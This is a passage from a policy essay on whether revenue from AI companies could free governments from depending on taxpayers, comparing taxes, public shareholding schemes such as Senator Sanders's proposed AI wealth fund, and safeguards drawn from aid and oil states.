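The last row describes a country where people lose their jobs to foreign AI and the government gets nothing in return. Its tax revenue falls from 70 to 42, but the ruler still needs taxpayers just as much. In this example, losing taxable wages does not weaken accountability unless the government has another source of revenue.

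The ruler in the example is also free to choose, unlike an elected government. The example shows what a ruler would gain by ignoring taxpayers, but voters or courts might still stop a government from doing so.

### Who could withhold the money?

In practice, someone could often withhold AI revenue from a government they disapproved of, though ordinary citizens seldom could. The example so far has assumed that the money arrives regardless.

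| Route | Who could withhold the money | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI companies' profits | The companies, by moving profits to another country | Merchants in early modern Europe |
| Tax on the use of AI | Providers, by under-reporting or leaving, and users, by buying less | Value-added tax |
| Public shareholding | Company directors, by reinvesting profits instead of paying dividends | A savings fund that holds shares |
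| State-owned AI | Foreign suppliers of chips, or nobody | Nationalised oil |
| Profits booked abroad, partly shared as transfers | The company and its home government | Foreign aid |

Profits may be the hardest of these to tax where the AI companies are foreign. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country with 2,000 simulated households, where robots take over routine work and AI takes over office work. A foreign AI company earns rent by charging local firms a licence fee well above its costs, as an American company might do in Britain. Local firms can deduct the fee from their taxable profits, so corporate tax collects little of it. In the model, without any other tax, rent worth 13.1 per cent of the country's output goes abroad every year.

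Wossnig then tried several taxes.

| Policy | Revenue from capital and AI (share of output) | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0% | 69% |
| 15 per cent tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10 per cent levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30 per cent tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Several measures combined | 5.2% | 48% |

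For comparison, taxes in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) averaged 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024 (OECD, 2025). A country that imports its AI might therefore lose much of its wage-tax revenue and replace only a small part of it. Output grows greatly in the simulation, so 5 per cent of it could still be a large sum. Even so, such a country looks more like the last row of the worked example than like a rentier state.

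Wossnig assumes that the rent is a quarter of the value produced in AI-assisted office work, and notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money in June 2026. Competition could shrink the rent, but Wossnig thinks it is more likely to grow, perhaps to a quarter of output, as AI takes over whole jobs. The figures for foreign ownership are less reliable, because foreign owners in the main version of the simulation can spend their income only on the country's assets, not its goods. A 30 per cent tax on licence fees would exceed what most tax treaties allow.

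If the AI companies are domestic, as in the United States, the rent stays in the country and the government can draw on it through ordinary taxes on wealth. The same technology could therefore give one government plenty of outside income and leave another short of money.

Hosting data centres does not make up for this. In the simulation, moving 80 per cent of the computing abroad made no difference to long-run revenue, because the lasting profit comes from owning the AI model. A government can still tax the buildings and the power they use. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia's legislators have approved what seems to be the first American tax directly on data centres' electricity, but they warn that such taxes may prompt companies to look for places that charge less.

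A government could instead tax AI use where the customers are. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on each unit of text that an AI system processes for a final customer, which a country could collect even if the model runs abroad. Ordinary people would pay some of the tax, as they do with value-added tax, and might notice it just as little. Only the provider sees everything its system does, so the government would need independent checks on the provider's reports.

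Public shareholding would give the government a stake in the companies it regulates. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by US Senator Bernie Sanders that would take shares from large AI companies through a one-time tax and put them in a public fund. The fund could collect dividends without raising money from taxpayers, and the government might hesitate to pass a safety rule that lowered those dividends.

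State ownership of AI would most closely resemble state ownership of oil after the nationalisations of the 1970s, because the revenue would go directly to the government rather than through a private owner. The government would still need chips, which few countries can make.

### Bargaining with companies instead of citizens

AI companies pay tax in a country as part of doing business. Like oil buyers, and unlike some donors, they have no aims for its citizens when they pay. But they may have much more power over the government than oil buyers do.

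In Bates and Lien's model, taxpayers with mobile assets get the best terms from governments, and few assets are as mobile as an AI model. A company can serve customers in one country from servers in another and book the profit in a third. If a few such companies supplied most of a government's budget, the government might still bargain over taxes, but with those companies rather than with citizens, much as Somaliland's president bargained with eight traders.

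If an AI company offered to pay more tax in return for lighter regulation, the government would probably agree. Citizens would gain nothing from the deal, just as they gain nothing when a donor pays their government to follow its orders on economic policy.

Governments could seize oil companies' assets, but this remedy may not work against AI companies. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that oil companies bought access to a resource in the host country, whereas AI companies offer to supply the resource themselves. Governments that seized oil companies' assets gained control of the wells. A government that seized a foreign AI company's data centre would get buildings and ageing chips, and the company might switch off the model from abroad.

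A large country where the companies are based has more bargaining power, because it can threaten to break them up, block their exports or restrict their access to its market. Its government could also use this power on the companies' behalf. Wossnig notes that the United States has already objected to other countries' taxes on digital services, the kind of tax that works best on AI rent in the simulation.

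### Soldiers and officials

Rulers funded by aid or oil still depend on the people who carry out their orders. Oil money did not stop soldiers in Chad from defecting, and American aid did not prevent Afghanistan's army from collapsing.

Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace many of the people who work in armies and government offices. They also expect better surveillance to make revolts easier to stop, which would remove the threat that pushed some Gulf rulers to share their wealth. A ruler would then need the loyalty of fewer people, which selectorate theory describes as a smaller winning coalition. This could weaken accountability even where AI brought the government no money.

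A ruler who relies on machines still depends on the people who maintain them and control their instructions. A president who replaced conscripts with a foreign company's drones would have less reason to fear a mutiny, but would have to worry more about the company or its government. Citizens would not necessarily gain from this dependence, since the supplier might want only to be paid.

### Countries without AI companies

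Irwin and colleagues point out that the most advanced models and chips are concentrated in a few countries, mainly the United States and China. If other countries lose taxable wages and cannot capture the rent from AI, some of their governments may come to depend on transfers from the countries or companies that own it. These would be aid-dependent states in the ordinary sense, and the evidence on aid would apply most directly to them.

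The payer's motives would matter, as they did in the Cold War. If the United States and China competed for allies, they might pay for loyalty and care little about elections. The money could also stop for reasons unrelated to the recipient, as American aid did in 2025. A government whose citizens had lost their wages to AI would find it even harder to replace the money with taxes than African governments did in 2025.

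A payer that also supplied the AI would have more power over the recipient. If a donor stops paying for a clinic today, the nurses still know how to treat patients. If the clinic, the tax office and the schools all ran on a donor's AI, the donor could withdraw the money and much of the state's ability to function at the same time.

### How far had revenue shifted by late 2026?

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplied about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They expect the intelligence curse to be taking hold when ordinary countries' budgets start to resemble those of resource-rich countries.

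There was no general move in that direction by 2024. Taxes on labour drove the OECD average to its record level that year. In a special study of 29 countries, employees' pay was the main source of personal income tax in all of them in 2023. Its share had fallen in most since 2011, as income from capital and self-employment grew. Among the 43 countries and territories with 2024 figures in the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, personal income tax revenue rose in 33, while corporate tax revenue fell in 22 and rose in 17.

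Large companies already matter to government revenue, though. Corporate tax averaged 17.3 per cent of tax revenue across 135 countries and territories in 2023, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026). The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026) puts large multinationals' share of corporate tax at 44.5 per cent in the 60 places with data, up from 42.8 per cent in 2017. If the two samples are comparable, large multinationals pay roughly 8 per cent of all tax. That is far too little to replace ordinary taxpayers, but the figures end in 2023 and don't cover any later shift.

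The South Korean companies Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make memory chips for AI data centres. South Korea's finance ministry expects their combined operating profit to rise from 91 trillion won in 2025 to 638 trillion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). The ministry forecasts that corporate tax will rise by 61 per cent to 136.4 trillion won (about $100 billion), which would be 28.5 per cent of tax revenue, up from about 23 per cent in 2025. For 2027, it expects 216.7 trillion won from corporate tax and 180 trillion from individual income tax, according to Park's *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (2026).

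These are forecasts, and the money comes from selling chips rather than from AI that replaces workers. The two companies had paid 11.2 trillion won in corporate tax by the end of June (The Korea Times, *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1*, 2026), only about 4 per cent of the 274 trillion won in national taxes that the government collected between January and July (Jun, *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*, 2026).

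The boom has also made Koreans more valuable as taxpayers. Revenue from individual income tax should rise by 17 per cent in 2026, partly because of bonuses in the chip industry. For now, South Korea resembles the row of the worked example in which outside income and earnings rise together. Profits can also fall quickly, so the government can't safely stop taxing workers. In 2024, South Korea's tax ratio fell by 1.5 percentage points and Norway's by 1.4, mainly because corporate tax revenue dropped, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024*.

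South Korean President Lee Jae Myung and other senior politicians have called for a national debate about how to use the windfall, while businesses and workers argue over how much of the companies' profits the state should claim (Jung (2026), in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*). This public attention fits the experiments in Ghana and Uganda, where people who knew about oil money and aid were as willing to defend them as they were to defend taxes.

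### What critics say

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, disputes several steps in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. It argues that even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the companies and machines and receive the income. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax more than half of it and distribute the revenue to people. The essay accepts that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they did not need. But it predicts that power would then pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials, who would probably keep it unless the AI systems pursued aims of their own.

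This disagreement matters less for accountability than it seems to, because most citizens lose their say in either case. The essay also concedes that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on, so everyone else would need the government to tax the owners and share the money. That remedy depends on citizens being able to make the government act, an ability they would lose if the argument is right.

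The essay is more persuasive about timing. A coup may succeed before anyone can respond, but a change in how governments are funded takes years and shows up in published accounts. South Korea's politicians are debating their windfall while most people still work and pay tax. Rich democracies would also start with courts, opposition parties and independent newspapers, which many oil states lacked. Oil has seldom brought down an established democracy, though none of the democracies studied depended on oil as heavily as a fully automated state might depend on AI.

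Critics can also point to Botswana and Cabo Verde, whose governments answered to voters while relying heavily on foreign money. Taxes are not the only source of accountability. But if AI took over most work everywhere, Cabo Verde's emigrants would have no wages to send home, and voters who lived on government payments would have more to lose by opposing the government.

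## Which safeguards would work for AI revenue

Most rich countries still fund themselves by taxing people's pay and spending, so they have time to decide how to handle AI revenue. Experience with aid and oil suggests that a safeguard works only if someone can withhold money or impose a penalty when the government breaks it, and if the ruler cannot replace or ignore that enforcer.

### Six safeguards compared

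The table applies these tests to the main safeguards that donors and oil producers have tried, along with the evidence for each.

| Safeguard | Who can withhold money or impose a penalty | Can the ruler replace or ignore them? | Evidence from aid and oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political conditions | The payer | Yes, with enough money from elsewhere | Some success in Africa after the Cold War, with disputed causes |
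| Several independent payers | Any payer, by leaving | Yes, if the others keep paying | Weak, and mostly about democracy aid |
| Savings fund with withdrawal limits | Parliament, a court or a foreign trustee | Usually, if an ordinary law sets the limit | Limits gave way in Chad and Timor-Leste, but Alaska's constitutional limit held |
| Co-signature and audit | A co-signer can block a payment, but an auditor can only report it | Yes, if the ruler appoints or funds them | One short success, in Liberia, under a willing president |
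| Universal dividend | Voters | Not easily in a democracy, but inflation or a budget crisis can hide a cut | Less poverty, little evidence on accountability |
| Broad tax that citizens notice | Taxpayers, by protesting or not paying | Only with enough other income | Small effects in experiments, large protests in Ghana and Kenya |

Political conditions are much less useful when a government taxes its own AI companies. There is no donor to set them, and a company that set conditions would probably ask for lighter regulation rather than fairer elections. Conditions could still help people in countries that depend on transfers from AI-rich states, if the paying state cares more about elections than about loyalty.

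Having several payers mainly protects the government, which still has income if one of them leaves. Even that protection may fail if the payers all get into trouble together, as donors did in 2025. Eight large technology companies with significant AI business make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). A slump in AI could hit most of them at once.

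Co-signature could work better in a rich democracy than it did in Liberia, because the second signer need not be a foreigner. Many American states elect a treasurer or auditor separately from the governor, so the governor can't dismiss them. The law could require such an official to approve each withdrawal from an AI fund. But an elected treasurer may belong to the governor's party, and one who refuses a popular payment may lose the next election.

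A broad tax relies on taxpayers as its enforcers, and they are the hardest enforcers to replace because no ruler can appoint a new set of them. AI threatens this safeguard more directly than the others, because people without earnings have little tax to withhold.

### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, has made the most detailed proposal for an AI wealth fund. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, released in June 2026, would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. Each would pay by issuing enough new shares to give the government half of the company. The tax would cover makers of AI chips, data centres and advanced robots as well as developers of large AI models. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

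An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the House Speaker. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would vote the government's shares and appoint representatives to company boards. They would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with the company's financial interests.

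Sanders said the commission's decisions would be "accountable to the public", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, which would let the public check its decisions to some extent. It would also draw its running costs from the fund, so a hostile administration could not withhold money from it as easily as Ghana's government could from its oil watchdog. But citizens could not remove a commissioner and could only vote for the politicians who choose the commissioners.

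To keep the president from controlling the commission, the bill allows members to be removed only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders released the text, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not give members of the Federal Trade Commission this protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar bodies without cause.

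The ruling would cover Sanders's commission only if voting the fund's shares counts as executive power, which the Court did not fully define. If it does, a president could dismiss commissioners who resisted and greatly influence half the votes in every large American AI company. Replacements would still have to come from the congressional leaders' lists and win Senate confirmation, but this is a weak check when the president's party controls Congress. The fund would then give the president more power without giving citizens more control.

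The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could limit presidential control of such bodies by requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority vote before they can act. Sanders's bill requires neither. If five of the seven commissioners had to agree, no party could act alone. However, either rule could also stop the commission from acting at all.

The fund could also be modelled on the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day, five of the nine justices sided with a Federal Reserve governor whom the president wanted to remove. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they reasoned that the bank belongs to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power. A fund that only held shares and paid out income might qualify for the same protection. A commission that steers companies towards goals set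 by Congress would be less likely to qualify, so Sanders may have to choose between a powerful commission and an independent one.

### What would fix the Sanders dividend?

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, on payments to the public and on services such as health care, education and housing. It does not guarantee anyone a payment, because Congress would have to pass a law releasing the money and decide how to divide it. The dividend would therefore compete with everything else in the budget, as Alaska's does.

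Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, as Tom's Hardware reports, and Sanders expects a first dividend of about $1,000 per person. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. A dividend of this size would leave almost nothing for health care or housing.

The money would also be hard to raise. Sanders said it would come from dividends, because the fund could not sell its shares. The fund would own half of the shares and receive the same dividend per share as other shareholders, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get $350 billion. Sanders accepted that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

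Once families relied on the dividend from Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed AI fund, a fall in the fund's value would cost them money, and it would probably come when tax revenue from AI companies was also falling. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, contends that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but that would not protect families from a smaller dividend. The fund would keep its shares in the industry being taxed, while Norway avoids much of this risk by investing its oil money abroad in thousands of companies.

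The bill's penalties apply to companies. One that underpays has to give up 60 per cent of its shares instead of 50. A government that spent the money on something else would face no penalty except from voters.

### Support and objections

About seven in ten Americans in a June 2026 survey supported taking half of these companies' stock, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). But Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

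On the right, the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* calls the transfer an inappropriate intrusion into private business and most likely an illegal taking of private property. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the law in court. Sanders replies that AI was built from the writing, art and research of millions of people, so the public is claiming something it helped to create.

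In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) criticises both Sanders and President Donald Trump, arguing that AI companies are too different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. Taxes on AI companies are also harder to enforce because, unlike oil fields, the companies can move. Sanders's bill would therefore treat a company as American for tax purposes if it moved abroad but kept its management and much of its business in the United States.

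### Shares by agreement

Trump prefers companies to hand over shares voluntarily. The federal government has announced about 30 deals for stakes in private companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. It bought its 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel with leftover grant money, so Congress did not have to vote on new spending. The American Action Forum reports that officials have also acquired stakes by using a defence production law and by converting government loans into shares. Parliaments gained power over rulers by controlling their money, but these deals let a president acquire valuable assets without asking Congress for money.

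OpenAI may give the government a 5 per cent stake and wants other AI companies to do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July. By that month the White House had not published who would hold any shares, vote them or receive the income, so nobody can say what would count as breaking the rules.

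Public shareholding could create a large conflict of interest. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) values a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion, and that value would grow with the company. Under OpenAI's offer, officials deciding whether to limit the release of one of its models would have a financial interest in the outcome. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. If so, the stake would be part of a bargain that leaves citizens out.

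According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, one option is to put the shares in "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts that a 2025 law created for children. Another is a national wealth fund. The accounts could protect citizens better. A later government could redirect a fund's income through an ordinary budget, but to recover shares from the accounts it would have to take property from millions of named owners. The constitutional rule that critics cite against Sanders's bill would then protect citizens. But the accounts would not give anyone more say over public spending, and adults would get nothing directly.

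### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents ideas that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". One is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in a wide range of companies, including ones that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The dividend would depend less on a few AI developers than it would under Sanders's bill. But OpenAI leaves policymakers and companies to work out together how to finance the fund, as The Decoder notes.

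Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately proposed taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares, according to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. If companies issue new shares to pay this tax, the fund's stake after n years is:

public stake = 1 − 0.975ⁿ

The fund would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and would need about 27 years to reach the 50 per cent that Sanders wants at once. A gradual tax shocks investors less and gives the government time to learn how to manage the shares, but it also gives every new Congress a chance to stop the transfers. A one-time transfer avoids this risk, as the American payments into the Pacific trust funds did.

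### Britain's proposed AI dividend

Britain has few AI companies whose shares it could take, but it controls some things that AI companies need. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a company to profit. Byrne, a senior Labour MP, would build it by expanding the £500 million AI investment fund that Britain launched in 2026.

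Electricity is one of these scarce assets. Britain has at least 500 data centres and another 315 projects have applied to join the grid, but companies such as Microsoft have been given connection dates as late as 2033. A government could offer an earlier date in return for shares. It would have to make the offer before the company built anything, just as the World Bank had the most power over Chad before the pipeline was built. But in Wossnig's simulation, most of the lasting profit goes to the owner of the AI model, so shares in a British data centre might earn much less than shares in the American company that uses it.

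LabourList (2026) published a related proposal for a fund that would earn royalties from public data. The fund would often license the data instead of selling it, so the government could stop supplying a company that broke the terms.

*We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (Byrne, 2026) presents Britain's use of its oil revenue as a mistake to avoid. Byrne's case is also partly about trust. In a poll he cites, 65 per cent of the British public expected AI's benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7 per cent expected people to share them fairly. But Britain has no written constitution that overrides its parliament, so an ordinary majority could repeal any limit on withdrawals from the fund. The grid and the data would give the government power over companies, but citizens would still need elections to control the government.

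### Taxes instead of shares

In January 2026, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood set out a framework for taxing an economy in which AI does most of the work. At first, as people earn less, the government would rely more on taxing their consumption. Later, if AI systems absorbed a large part of the economy's output, taxes on human consumption would no longer be enough, and the government would have to tax those systems.

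The framework is about how to raise revenue efficiently and fairly, but it also affects accountability. Taxing consumption would keep almost everyone a taxpayer, but people tend not to notice a tax hidden in prices. If most of their money came from the government, they would also have little power to withhold the tax. The second stage would replace millions of taxpayers with the few companies that own the AI.

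Under the tax on AI use that Irwin and colleagues propose, AI providers would hand over the money, but customers would pay some of it through higher prices. A government could make the tax easier to notice by requiring providers to show it separately on every bill. This would cost little, but a government that wanted to avoid protests would have no reason to do it.

AI companies have also suggested taxes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains could pay for a basic income. OpenAI wants to update the tax base to keep pensions and health care funded. These taxes would give the government less direct control over companies than public shareholding would, and legislators could debate the rates in public. But they leave open how citizens could respond if the government collected the money and stopped paying the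 basic income.

### Who could replace the donor?

Courts are a natural safeguard because a government cannot easily cut off a judge's pay, but judges can enforce only the protections that the law contains. Alaska's constitution did not guarantee the dividend, so the state's Supreme Court did not protect it. In *Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court struck down a protection that Congress had written. A law could help by giving each resident the right to a fixed payment and the right to sue for it. But a legislature could repeal that law, and a ruler who appointed loyal judges could ignore it.

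A constitutional rule is harder to repeal. In Alaska, two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters have to approve an amendment, so voters can stop politicians from spending the fund's principal. Three-quarters of the states have to approve an amendment to the US constitution, so a national rule would be hard to repeal but also very hard to pass. Someone still has to enforce a constitutional rule. Ghana's local governments received far less oil money than the country's constitution requires.

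In a federation, states could enforce a claim to AI revenue better than individual citizens could. If each American state had a legal right to part of the national AI revenue, a president who withheld it would face 50 governments with lawyers, budgets and representatives in Congress. They would have a strong reason to act together, much as England's nobles did when the crown could tax all of them. But a federal government could buy off some states with extra money. The states would also be receiving outside income, which has coincided with less competitive elections for governor in oil and coal states. Giving states the money might therefore protect citizens from the president but weaken their control over their governors.

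Treaties can provide an outside enforcer. The European Union is probably the closest example for a richer state. In December 2022, its governments froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding because of corruption risks. A year later, the European Commission released about €10 billion of other frozen money just before a summit at which Hungary could block talks on Ukraine's membership. The Commission said it released the money because Hungary had reformed its courts, but critics saw it as a trade for Hungary's cooperation. Like Cold War donors, a treaty partner may put other priorities ahead of enforcement.

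The treaty partner also needs something to withhold. Hungary depended on EU money, and the Marshall Islands depends on American money. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, doesn't depend on foreign grants. Countries that supply it with chips and chipmaking equipment could withhold them, but they would be risking their own trade and security to protect American taxpayers. Treaties therefore seem more useful for countries that receive a share of AI revenue than for those that collect it.

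### Do the rules have to come first?

The worked example shows why a government might keep a promise about AI revenue early on and break it later. Suppose a law makes the government pay all its AI revenue, A, to citizens and tax the payments at 50 per cent. A ruler who obeys has tax potential of T + 0.5A, concedes accountability of 0.6 and controls:

money if the ruler obeys = 0.49 × (T + 0.5A)

A ruler who breaks the law keeps A. Suppose that taxpayers then retaliate by paying only what the ruler can take by force, which is 40 per cent of T:

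money if the ruler breaks the law = 0.4T + A

| Situation | AI revenue (A) | Tax potential (T) | Money if the ruler obeys | Money if the ruler breaks the law | Penalty needed from someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little AI revenue | 5 | 100 | 50.2 | 45 | None |
| More AI revenue | 30 | 100 | 56.4 | 70 | About 14 |
| More AI revenue and lower earnings | 30 | 60 | 36.8 | 54 | About 17 |

With T at 100, taxpayers alone can enforce the law until AI revenue reaches about 12. After that, the ruler gains by breaking the law whatever taxpayers do. The threshold depends on invented numbers, and the example leaves out elections, which could remove the ruler. But it suggests that citizens should use their bargaining power as taxpayers, while they still have it, to create another enforcer that will outlast it.

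Chad and Alaska both made their rules early. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* reports that Alaska's fund received its first money in 1977, a year after a constitutional amendment created it. Alaskans were still paying state income tax at the time. Chad's law soon failed, but the principal of Alaska's fund has survived for half a century.

Chad's rulers could amend their law themselves, while Alaska's politicians needed voters' approval to change the constitution. The legal form of the rule cannot fully explain the different outcomes, because Alaska was also a rich democracy at peace and Chad was fighting rebels. But within Alaska, where the other conditions were the same, the constitutional protection held even though the dividend formula, which was in ordinary law, failed.

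Early rules can miss revenue because nobody yet knows where it will come from. Chad's law, for example, did not cover the oil companies' income taxes. Sanders's bill covers AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The Treasury Secretary would have to update that threshold every year as training methods improved, which would give an official who answers to the president some influence over which companies pay. A rule that covered all unusually high profits would leave fewer gaps but would also apply to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

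Governments can keep an existing tax more easily than they can design a rule for future revenue. Alaska abolished its income tax soon after oil money arrived, and has struggled to agree on how to pay for both services and dividends. A country that expects large AI revenue could keep collecting a visible income tax even when it no longer needs all the money, and return the surplus as a dividend. People would still file tax returns and argue about rates, and the government would keep the records and staff it would need if AI profits fell.
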